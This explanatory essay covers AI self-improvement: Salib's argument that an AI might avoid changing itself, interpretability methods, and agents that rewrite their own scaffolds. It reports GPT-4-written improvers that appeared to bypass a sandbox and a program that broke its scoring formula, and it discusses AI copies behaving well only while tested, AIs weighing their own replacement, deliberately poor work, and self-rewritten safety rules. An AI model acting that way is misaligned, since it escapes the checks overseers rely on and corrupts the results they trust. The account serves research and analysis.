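Suppose a bank's program has a function that calculates monthly income, and both the loan rule and the credit limits use it. If a programmer leaves overtime pay out of the calculation to make loans stricter, credit limits will fall too. Similarly, one edit affected two outputs in the small loan network. But here the programmer can search the code for every use of the function, notice the credit limits, and write a separate function for loans.

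The programmer can also use the search to decide which tests to run again. There is little reason to retest the code that prints addresses if it never uses the income function or anything that depends on it. In a transformer, every question passes through the edited matrix, so no subject is obviously safe to leave untested. Fang and colleagues' condition ΔK₀ = 0 is an attempt to create a boundary like those between a program's modules, but they had to estimate K₀, which represents the knowledge the edit should leave unchanged.

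This advantage comes from the program's structure, so a badly organised program may not have it. If many parts of the bank's software can read and change the same variables, a programmer may have to test nearly everything after each edit. Tests can miss things in either kind of system, but in a well-divided program it is much easier to know which parts to check.

### Would an AI risk changing itself?

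A system that can't predict the side effects of a change can't be sure the changed version will have the same goals. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this might discourage an AI from improving itself at all.

According to the standard account of AI risk, as summarised in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2023), greater ability is useful for almost any goal, so an AI that could improve itself would do so repeatedly until people could no longer control it. Salib objects that the AI would be in the same position as its makers, creating something more capable than itself that might have different goals.

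Salib argues that it makes no difference whether the AI builds a separate successor or rewrites its own code, because a new version with different goals will want to keep them. The original might be able to stop just before its goals began to drift, but he doubts it could recognise that moment unless it had solved interpretability and could monitor the relevant parts of itself.

He said on a Lawfare podcast that if AIs can recognise the risk before they can improve themselves, the danger of recursive self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than the standard account suggests. An AI that could improve itself before it understood the risk would not have this reason to hold back.

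How much lower depends on what the AI stands to gain. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it stays as it is, 50 if it improves and keeps the goal, and none if it improves and loses the goal. Improving is worthwhile if the chance of keeping the goal is above 20%. If a version with different goals would actively work against the original, so that the outcome was −50 units instead of 0, the chance has to be above 60%. But if people are about to replace the AI, so that staying the same would achieve only 1 unit, the chance only has to be above 2% in the first case and 51% in the second. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that is unlikely to be replaced and has a lot to lose.

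*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite: AIs able to improve themselves probably will, for the reason Salib disputes. They might become able to understand and edit their weights, or they might design a more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. The page agrees that an AI that wants to change won't necessarily change in a way people would like.

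An AI could reduce the risk by testing a changed copy before giving it any power. The original would still be in charge, so it wouldn't matter if a copy with different goals didn't want to change back. Fan's model did something similar when it withdrew edits that had failed its checks. But tests often miss rare problems. If a copy behaves badly in response to one question in 1,000, 500 randomly chosen questions have only a 39% chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000. A copy that could recognise the test might also behave well until the test was over.

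The original system could also try to copy its goals through training, by writing the successor's training examples or grading its answers, much as developers now do for AI systems. But different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A hospital scheduler whose goal is short waiting times will make the same decisions as one whose goal is short *reported* waiting times, as long as the reports are accurate. Training can also have effects beyond the subject of its examples, as in emergent misalignment, where the examples concerned only code but the models learned something much broader.

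Some improvements carry little of this risk. An AI that ran the same program on faster processors would keep the same goals, and it might be able to prove that a faster piece of code always gave the same output as the old one. An AI with a simple goal might also find it easier to check that a successor shared it. Even a cautious AI could therefore improve itself a good deal. These approaches help less with large changes to what a network has learned, because proofs about such changes are the hardest to find and the Löbian obstacle would remain even if the code were readable.

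Salib's argument also assumes that the AI has fairly stable goals and wants to preserve them. A system trained to complete whatever task it receives may have no such preference, and would then modify itself if the task required it. If only some AIs refrain from modifying themselves, the others will be the ones that improve. Developers also have reasons to want better systems and can order the changes themselves. A reluctant AI could refuse to help or do the work badly, but its developers could give the job to another model.

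## Reading a network well enough to redesign it

Salib doubted that an AI could tell when a change would alter its goals unless it had solved interpretability, which researchers are still far from doing. They can identify many of the concepts a large network uses and trace some of its computations, but they can rarely follow everything that leads to an answer. A few designers have already used such findings to build or train better networks.

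### Separating the features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has units. It gives each concept its own direction in the space of its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and these directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network trained to recover these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models.

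The autoencoder turns an activation x into the strengths f of a large number of features, then tries to rebuild x from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)
x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches a feature off. Each d is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the w's, b's and d's to minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

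The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which favours using only a few.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly with 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. All three directions have length 1, so if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for using the first two and 0.5 for using the third. Training therefore favours the third feature alone. If that feature is active mainly in texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher can label it "Golden Gate Bridge".

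Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for things like security vulnerabilities in code. Strengthening or weakening a feature often changed the model's behaviour in a way that fitted the feature's label, so the labels have some predictive value.

The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Making them larger also had diminishing returns. The smallest had about 1 million features, 2% of which never switched on in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The largest had about 34 million, 65% of which never switched on, so a 32-fold increase in size produced only about 11 times as many working features.

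### Tracing a sum

A list of features doesn't show how a model combines them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace this in another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward parts, made of 30 million features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and later ones.
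2. Run the replacement on a prompt. Copy the attention patterns from the original model, and add error terms wherever the two models differ.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer, and drop the weak contributions.
4. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with related meanings.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

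The replacement in step 1 is called a cross-layer transcoder. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) explains that single-layer transcoders would tend to find the same concept again at each layer and fill the graph with duplicates.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the answer as "near 92". The other used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which led to "ends in 5". Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

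The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no obvious connection to arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

An engineer who adjusted the feature to improve the model's arithmetic could therefore also damage its citations. Engineers can anticipate some of these side effects by looking at the texts that activate a feature, but they may miss others.

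Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of the model's computation. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another. When a graph worked, a trained researcher could often spot the main steps in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting follow-up tests.

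Some of this work can be automated. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well a feature's label matched the texts that activated it. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) automated the grouping of features by varying the concepts in a prompt and combining features that responded in similar ways. Their simplified versions of two graphs about state capitals scored an average of 0.53 out of 1 for how much of the route from prompt to answer ran through identified features. The method could save researchers time on familiar examples, but two graphs about capitals are weak evidence of how it would perform on harder cases.

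### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a narrower kind of information, namely concepts that a model could put into words if someone asked. They slightly changed a hidden state h in one layer, in effect, and measured how this would change the model's final hidden states at that word and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix, J, for each layer. The scores for possible words are then

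softmax(W·norm(J·h))

where W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final hidden state into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts them into probabilities. The averaging matters because one prompt would show only what the model was about to say there, whereas the average shows what a hidden state generally disposes it to say.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, the highest-scoring words included "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the technique and reproduces a small example on an open model.

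This method picks out a part of the activations that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer, yet it had most of the influence on what the model could report. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and replaced its choice internally with another before it answered. When they swapped only the part of each concept inside the J-space, the new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. The rate was 5% when they swapped only the part outside, which was about 93% of the concept by the same measure of variation.

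Activations outside the J-space still affect behaviour. When the next word in a passage should be an adjective, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. It did appear when the model was asked to name the part of speech. This is a fairly clear example of Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge in a network and knowledge available to the network, except that this model could make the knowledge available on request.

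### Leaving out most of the weights

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

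They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it, called a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuit for closing strings had nine connections. One unit detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head carried that information to the end of the string.

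A second circuit decided whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by averaging open brackets over all the preceding text instead of totaling them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model closes two brackets if open brackets make up more than 15% of the tokens so far. With ten tokens, a list inside another list has two open brackets, or 20%, and a simple list has one, or 10%, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the share of open brackets falls to 5% and the model closes only one. A stray bracket in an earlier comment can cause the opposite mistake by raising a simple list's share to 20%.

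Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then provoked them in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Reading a network can add to testing in this way, since an engineer who tested a thousand short lists might never have noticed the problem. The circuit also shows that the model needs a way to count that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

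Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with simple translations between the two models' activations. When they changed "double quotation mark" to "single quotation mark" in the sparse model's activations and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

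*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The old claim was therefore right about ordinary networks in this respect, but their weights are obscure because of how people train them, and weights in general need not be.

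### From a network to a program

Researchers can sometimes replace the weights of a small enough network with ordinary code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that does this automatically for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update a hidden state as they go.

Suppose a network has learned to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Its hidden state might be a pair of awkward decimals, but if those pairs always fall into two clusters, MIPS can call the clusters 0 and 1. It then records how the network moves between them:

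| Current state | Next input | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Finally, it searches for a short formula that fits the table and writes that formula in Python. In this case, the formula is "the new state is 1 if the current state and the input differ".

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that wrote programs in the usual way, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. Language models have become much better at programming since GPT-4, so the comparison is less impressive now, but MIPS got its programs entirely from the trained networks, without learning from code written by people.

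This is close to the redescription that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought networks lacked. Once the knowledge is written as a program, someone can change "odd" to "even" by editing one line. But MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks, although they had exact answers and short solutions.

### Has reading led to better networks?

H3, a language-model architecture that Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is an early case in which studying what networks could do led to a better design. They wanted to improve state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text and need less computation than transformers on long passages, but were worse at language. One of their tests was associative recall, in which a model that has read "a 2, c 4, b 3", for example, should respond to "c" with "4". Transformers could do this, and interpretability researchers had already found attention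 circuits that perform a similar kind of recall. Existing state-space models struggled, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to store earlier items and compare them with later ones. It came close to transformers at predicting text.

The H3 design came mostly from testing small models on well-chosen tasks, with little need to read individual weights. The redesign was also a change to the architecture, which people write as code. H3 therefore supports Chalmers's point about improving the process instead of the product, and suggests that partial understanding helps.

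Gurnee and colleagues' research led to a new way of training. If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words, changing what it would say about a situation might also change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They didn't train it on ethical behaviour itself, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that their account of the model helped them predict the effect of a change. Even so, people devised the method, and ordinary training found the new weights.

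A much stronger claim, made in 2023, is that if AI systems could interpret networks automatically, a system might extract its own skills, rewrite them as efficient code and improve itself without an expensive training run. Researchers had already worked out how a small transformer did modular addition (adding, then taking a remainder), and its method was far more roundabout than the few machine instructions a programmer would use. Training also has to proceed by small improvements, the same limit that Yudkowsky saw in evolution. On this view, much better algorithms may exist than those training has found, and interpretability would give a system a starting point for designing them.

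The main reply is that arithmetic is a special case. Programmers know how to write short code for it, but recognizing a face or writing a poem may depend on a huge number of learned associations that no short program can replace. Planning may be in between. Its basic search procedure could be a few lines of code, but deciding which possibilities are worth searching takes the kind of judgement that networks learn from experience. A skill rewritten as code may also stop improving as new data arrives, unless the code can learn.

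How much faster a system could get depends on how much of its computation goes to skills that, like arithmetic, code could do with very little computation. Rewriting those skills as code would make the system only about 5% faster if they took up 5% of its computation, but ten times faster if they took up 90%. Nobody knows the share for a large model. MIPS shows that extraction can work for short algorithms, while Gao and colleagues warn that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. For now the reply seems stronger, at least as an objection to rewriting a whole model as code.

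### Can a model describe itself?

So far, people have done most of the reading of networks. A self-modifying system would have an advantage if it could report its own internal workings, but its reports can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph showed that the model had instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in training required the two to match.

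Models can report some of their internal states under the right conditions. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to its activations while it processed the prompt. In most trials, the model named the concept only when reporting what it had detected.

Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether models have information about themselves that an outsider could not get by observing them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes several of these experiments. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some private information. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared 21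 models' statements about language with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's statements matched the probabilities of similar models as well as they matched its own. Betley and colleagues found that models could describe tendencies they had acquired through fine-tuning, such as risk-seeking.

A system that knows it has become risk-seeking might check its last round of fine-tuning, but that knowledge wouldn't identify which weights to change. A system also doesn't need private knowledge to improve itself. Fan's model had tools for measuring its hidden states and weights, so it could study itself much as an outside researcher would.

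### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think self-knowledge is more fundamental than this. They argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only above an "introspection threshold", where it has a complete description of itself and can simulate its own operation. The idea comes from John von Neumann, who showed in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself by carrying a blueprint that it both follows and copies.

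A short instruction can do something similar: Write down the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write down the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it will reproduce the whole instruction. Programs that print their own code work the same way.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a system needs an arrangement like this if it is finite, receives none of its own code from outside, and can work out and make any edit to any part of itself. The proof is short:

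1. One possible edit is to change nothing. To make it, the system has to write out its own complete code.
2. It can't simply store a copy of that code inside itself, because a part of a finite text is always shorter than the whole.
3. Nobody else supplies the code, so the system must contain a description of its working parts and a way to expand that description into the complete code.

Step 1 depends on how the system makes changes. In the paper's formal model, each version writes out the full code of the next one. A computer that can overwrite its own memory could instead change one weight without listing the others. Irie's matrix changes itself roughly like this. The proof therefore applies better to systems that produce a complete successor than to those that edit themselves in place.

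The assumption in step 3 is even more restrictive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem no longer applies if a person gives a model its own weights or the hardware lets it read them, but they say such a system would still depend on outside support and so would not be fully autonomous. That is a reasonable definition of autonomy, but it makes the threshold much less of a practical barrier. Almost any program can read its own file through the operating system, and Fan's model and SelfWrite both had access to their weights. A developer who wanted a system to improve itself would have little reason to withhold its weights.

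A computer stores each of a language model's weights as a fixed string of bits, so it can copy them exactly any number of times. This counters another doubt raised by Zhang and colleagues, that a model could hold an exact description of itself, because its weights are numbers and small errors might build up from one version to the next. They point out more convincingly that the weights of today's models are far too large to fit in the text a model can read at once. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each, for example, takes up 54 gigabytes. A system can get around this by writing programs to examine a few matrices at a time, as Fan's model did, though it may miss how the matrices work together.

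A model that could reproduce all its weights might still be unable to explain what any of them does. The paper includes a separate theorem that no program can correctly determine for every possible successor whether it would perform well enough. This limit applies to symbolic programs as much as to neural networks, so even a system with perfectly readable code would have to rely partly on tests or on proofs about particular changes.

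Under the paper's formal model, a system that can rewrite every part of itself, as EURISKO's heuristics at first could, can also rewrite any safety rule in its own code, including the part that checks whether the rule is still there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a rule is secure only if something outside the system enforces it and the system cannot change that enforcer.

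## Agents that rewrite the program around a fixed network

Since 2023, several research groups have used language models' skill at editing programs to let a model rewrite its own scaffold while its weights stay fixed. These systems combine all three families in the old claim. An opaque neural network proposes changes to readable code, and a search, often evolutionary, keeps the changes that score well.

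### A program that improves programs, including itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is itself a program, so it can also work on its own code.

For that it needs a way of scoring improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average score of the programs that an improver produces:

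score(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

Here I is the improver, L is the language model, s is the starting program for a task, and u is the task's scoring function. In each round, t, the current improver works on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(score, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Suppose the first improver turns two weak programs into programs that score 60% and 70%. Its own score is the average, 65%. It then prompts the model for new versions of its own code and runs each one on the same two weak programs. If one version gets them to 66% and 80%, that version scores 73%, so it replaces the first improver and carries out the next round.

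The main test was a noisy version of the parity problem. A program is given strings of 10 bits, each with a label for whether some unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings correctly. The average score on new examples rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3%.

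GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them with code that was too simple or wrong. One of its strategies replaced random pieces of text, with a small chance of changing each line. This did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver, which was longer. EURISKO's blind edits had failed on long heuristics for much the same reason.

GPT-4's strategies included keeping several good versions at once and improving a program one function at a time. One improver it developed on the parity problem also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

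In an early version of the parity test, one program scored an accuracy of over 1,000% by returning its answers in a format that broke the scoring formula. Zelikman and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 new versions of an improver that had to run its code in a sandbox, a restricted environment. About 42 versions appeared to bypass the sandbox, and GPT-4 usually gave efficiency as the reason in its code comments. A written warning did not reduce the rate.

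### An archive of agents

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad round could spoil the rounds after it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept an archive of them instead. The system tests each rewrite on programming tasks and doesn't need a proof that it is an improvement.

The archive contains coding agents. Each is a Python program that gives a language model tools for reading, writing and running code. The first agent had just two tools, a command line and a simple file editor. The loop is:

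1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give OpenAI's o1 model the parent's code and a log of a task it failed. Ask for one general improvement, in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. Have the parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carry out the request on its own code. The result is a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On SWE-bench, test the most promising agents on another 140.
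5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Start again.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and hidden tests check whether an agent's fix works. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages.

The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

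w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The first part favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few chances. With an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | w | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
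| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

A has the best score, but B is the most likely parent because nobody has tried to build on it yet. Even C has a reasonable chance. Lower-scoring agents are worth building on because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In the SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

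### What the agents changed, and how much it helped

The first agent's editor could only display or overwrite a whole file. To correct one line in a 1,000-line file, the model had to write out all 1,000 lines again, and any slip could change something else. One descendant added an option to view a range of lines. A later one replaced the overwriting command with one that swaps a given passage for another. The new command makes no change if the old text is missing, or if it appears more than once, since the command might then edit the wrong place. The agent also wrote tests for the command.

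A human programmer could easily have thought of this change, but it helps an agent with every later edit, including edits to itself. This is how progress on programming tasks could turn into recursive self-improvement.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the gain on the search tasks was evidently luck or specific to those tasks.

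Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row matters most for recursion. When the first agent did all the editing, its descendants still improved by 19 points on SWE-bench, so most of the 30-point gain didn't depend on agents getting better at editing agents. The other 11 points are evidence that they got better at it. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes.

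Both versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the one with a fixed editor cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the other version. The fixed-editor version might have closed some of the gap with a larger budget, although its progress had already slowed.

The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent from the original run solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%, perhaps because the stronger model depended less on what the agent had added.

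The SWE-bench scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. Comparisons between versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine are still informative because every version used the same model and was given the same kind of test.

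### Choosing parents by their descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that solves more programming tasks is also better at modifying itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead estimates an agent's potential for self-improvement from the combined performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as a way to approximate the ideal Gödel machine, which would also count the later rewrites that a change makes possible.

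Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 45%, and another solves 40% but its descendants average 55%. If both have the same number of working children, the Darwin Gödel Machine favors the first, while a measure based on descendants favors the second. But a new agent has no descendants, so a search using that measure has to use some of its tests to find out how good they will be.

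The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes each change after looking at a single failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two other ways to find improvements. One is to look at an agent's attempts at several tasks together, and the other is to compare its attempt at a task with an attempt by an agent from a different line. The comparison could show, for example, that the other agent ran the tests before editing anything.

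*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that Wang's system scored 56.7% and Liu's scored 78.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks. The two systems used different language models, so the gap is weak evidence of which search is better.

### Rewriting the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the human-written instructions that o1 followed to diagnose failures. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also led by Jenny Zhang, removed this restriction by putting a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself.

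The first meta agent was very simple. Its descendants added code to record scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one run, the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. According to a note in the memory, generation 55 was the most accurate, at 63%, but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, at 61%. The note included a recommendation to combine the two.

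On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the extra freedom brought no clear benefit in programming. It helped more on other tasks. In predicting acceptances, hyperagents had a median score of 71% over five runs, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose instructions were all about programming, had a median of zero. After people rewrote those instructions for the new task, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

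Another task was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. After practising on rewards for walking, the agents had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made it jump. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

To test whether the meta agents had learned anything general, Zhang and colleagues applied hyperagents from these two tasks to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agents fixed and gave them 50 iterations to improve a task agent.

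| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is unusually direct evidence that a system got better at making improvements, because almost all the benefit came from the part that makes them. But the size of the gain is misleading, because the starting task agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and any meta agent that fixed the format would have gained a lot at once. In a longer test, where the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% after 200 iterations and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant either. The earlier experience seems to have given the hyperagents a head start rather than a higher limit.

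Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. People still chose the tasks and the scoring, and the language model's weights never changed. In the main experiments, people also fixed the rule for selecting parents.

### The ceiling set by frozen weights

A system that rewrites only its scaffold might eventually run into the limits of its model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out this argument formally. They describe the system as

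S = (W, C)

where W is the model's frozen weights and C is the scaffold, which can change. V(z) is the quality of a piece of work z, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If quality starts at 0.2, all future gains together can't exceed 0.8. A gain of 0.1 per round could therefore last for at most eight rounds, and in an endless series of rounds the gains must shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then make two assumptions:

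- A change to C can enlarge the set of edits that the system is able to make, even though W stays the same.
- No scaffold that the model can build will produce work of a quality above some limit V\*(W), which depends on the weights.

The system therefore levels off at or below the limit V\*(W), and getting past it requires new weights or a new architecture. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where sharper tools let the hands do more but can't make them more dexterous.

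The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, and it doesn't establish how high the limit is. A network that makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers can write a short program that multiplies them perfectly. In principle, it could also write the code to train a better network and then use that network as a tool. The original weights would still be frozen, but they would no longer limit the agent much. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between proving that an agent has improved and proving that it can solve a task beyond its available resources.

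Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn, based on the first assumption, that frozen weights alone don't show that the set of reachable edits is fixed. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation and keep it for later rounds. The agent could then check fixes that it couldn't check before, so it could make edits that used to be out of reach. A developer who reassesses a system's safety only after new training would miss this change.

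A system that only picks its agents' best answer can't do better than the best agent could, so adding more agents would not raise its ceiling. The strength of the model matters more. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process while it ran. This approach beat more conventional procedures with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one, which fits STOP's results with GPT-3.5.

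Their own evidence for levelling off is weaker. They gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 problems, and the stronger model's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the problems still unsolved after each round were fewer and harder, so the gains might have shrunk even without a ceiling. In a separate study of real software development, people also changed less code as a session went on, whether they used AI or worked before such tools existed.

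They propose an experiment that would settle more, though they haven't run it. It would keep one model and give it increasingly capable scaffolds:

1. no tools
2. the ability to run tests
3. the ability to search the code as well
4. the ability to write new tools and keep them

The researchers would count how many problems the model could solve with each scaffold in at least one of many attempts. If the count never rose, these scaffolds would not be expanding the range of problems the model can solve.

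The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% with the same weights can't settle this question, because some of its changes let an agent make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The first agent might have solved some of the same tasks with more attempts. But the results do show that a poor scaffold can hide a difference between models. In the first agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0%, about the same as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the best agent, it scored 59.5% and the older model scored 50.0%.

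### Which part modifies which

The neural network in these systems does not modify itself, because its weights do not change. The improvements are in the Python code, which is why they still worked when Zhang and colleagues swapped in another model. The Darwin Gödel Machine can be seen as a symbolic program that a neural network edits, and the old claim that symbolic programs are easier to modify than neural networks seems right here. Zhang and colleagues left the training of new models for later because it takes so much computation. Code is also easier to restore. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps every working version of an agent intact, whereas SEAL gradually got worse at earlier tasks as it learned new ones.

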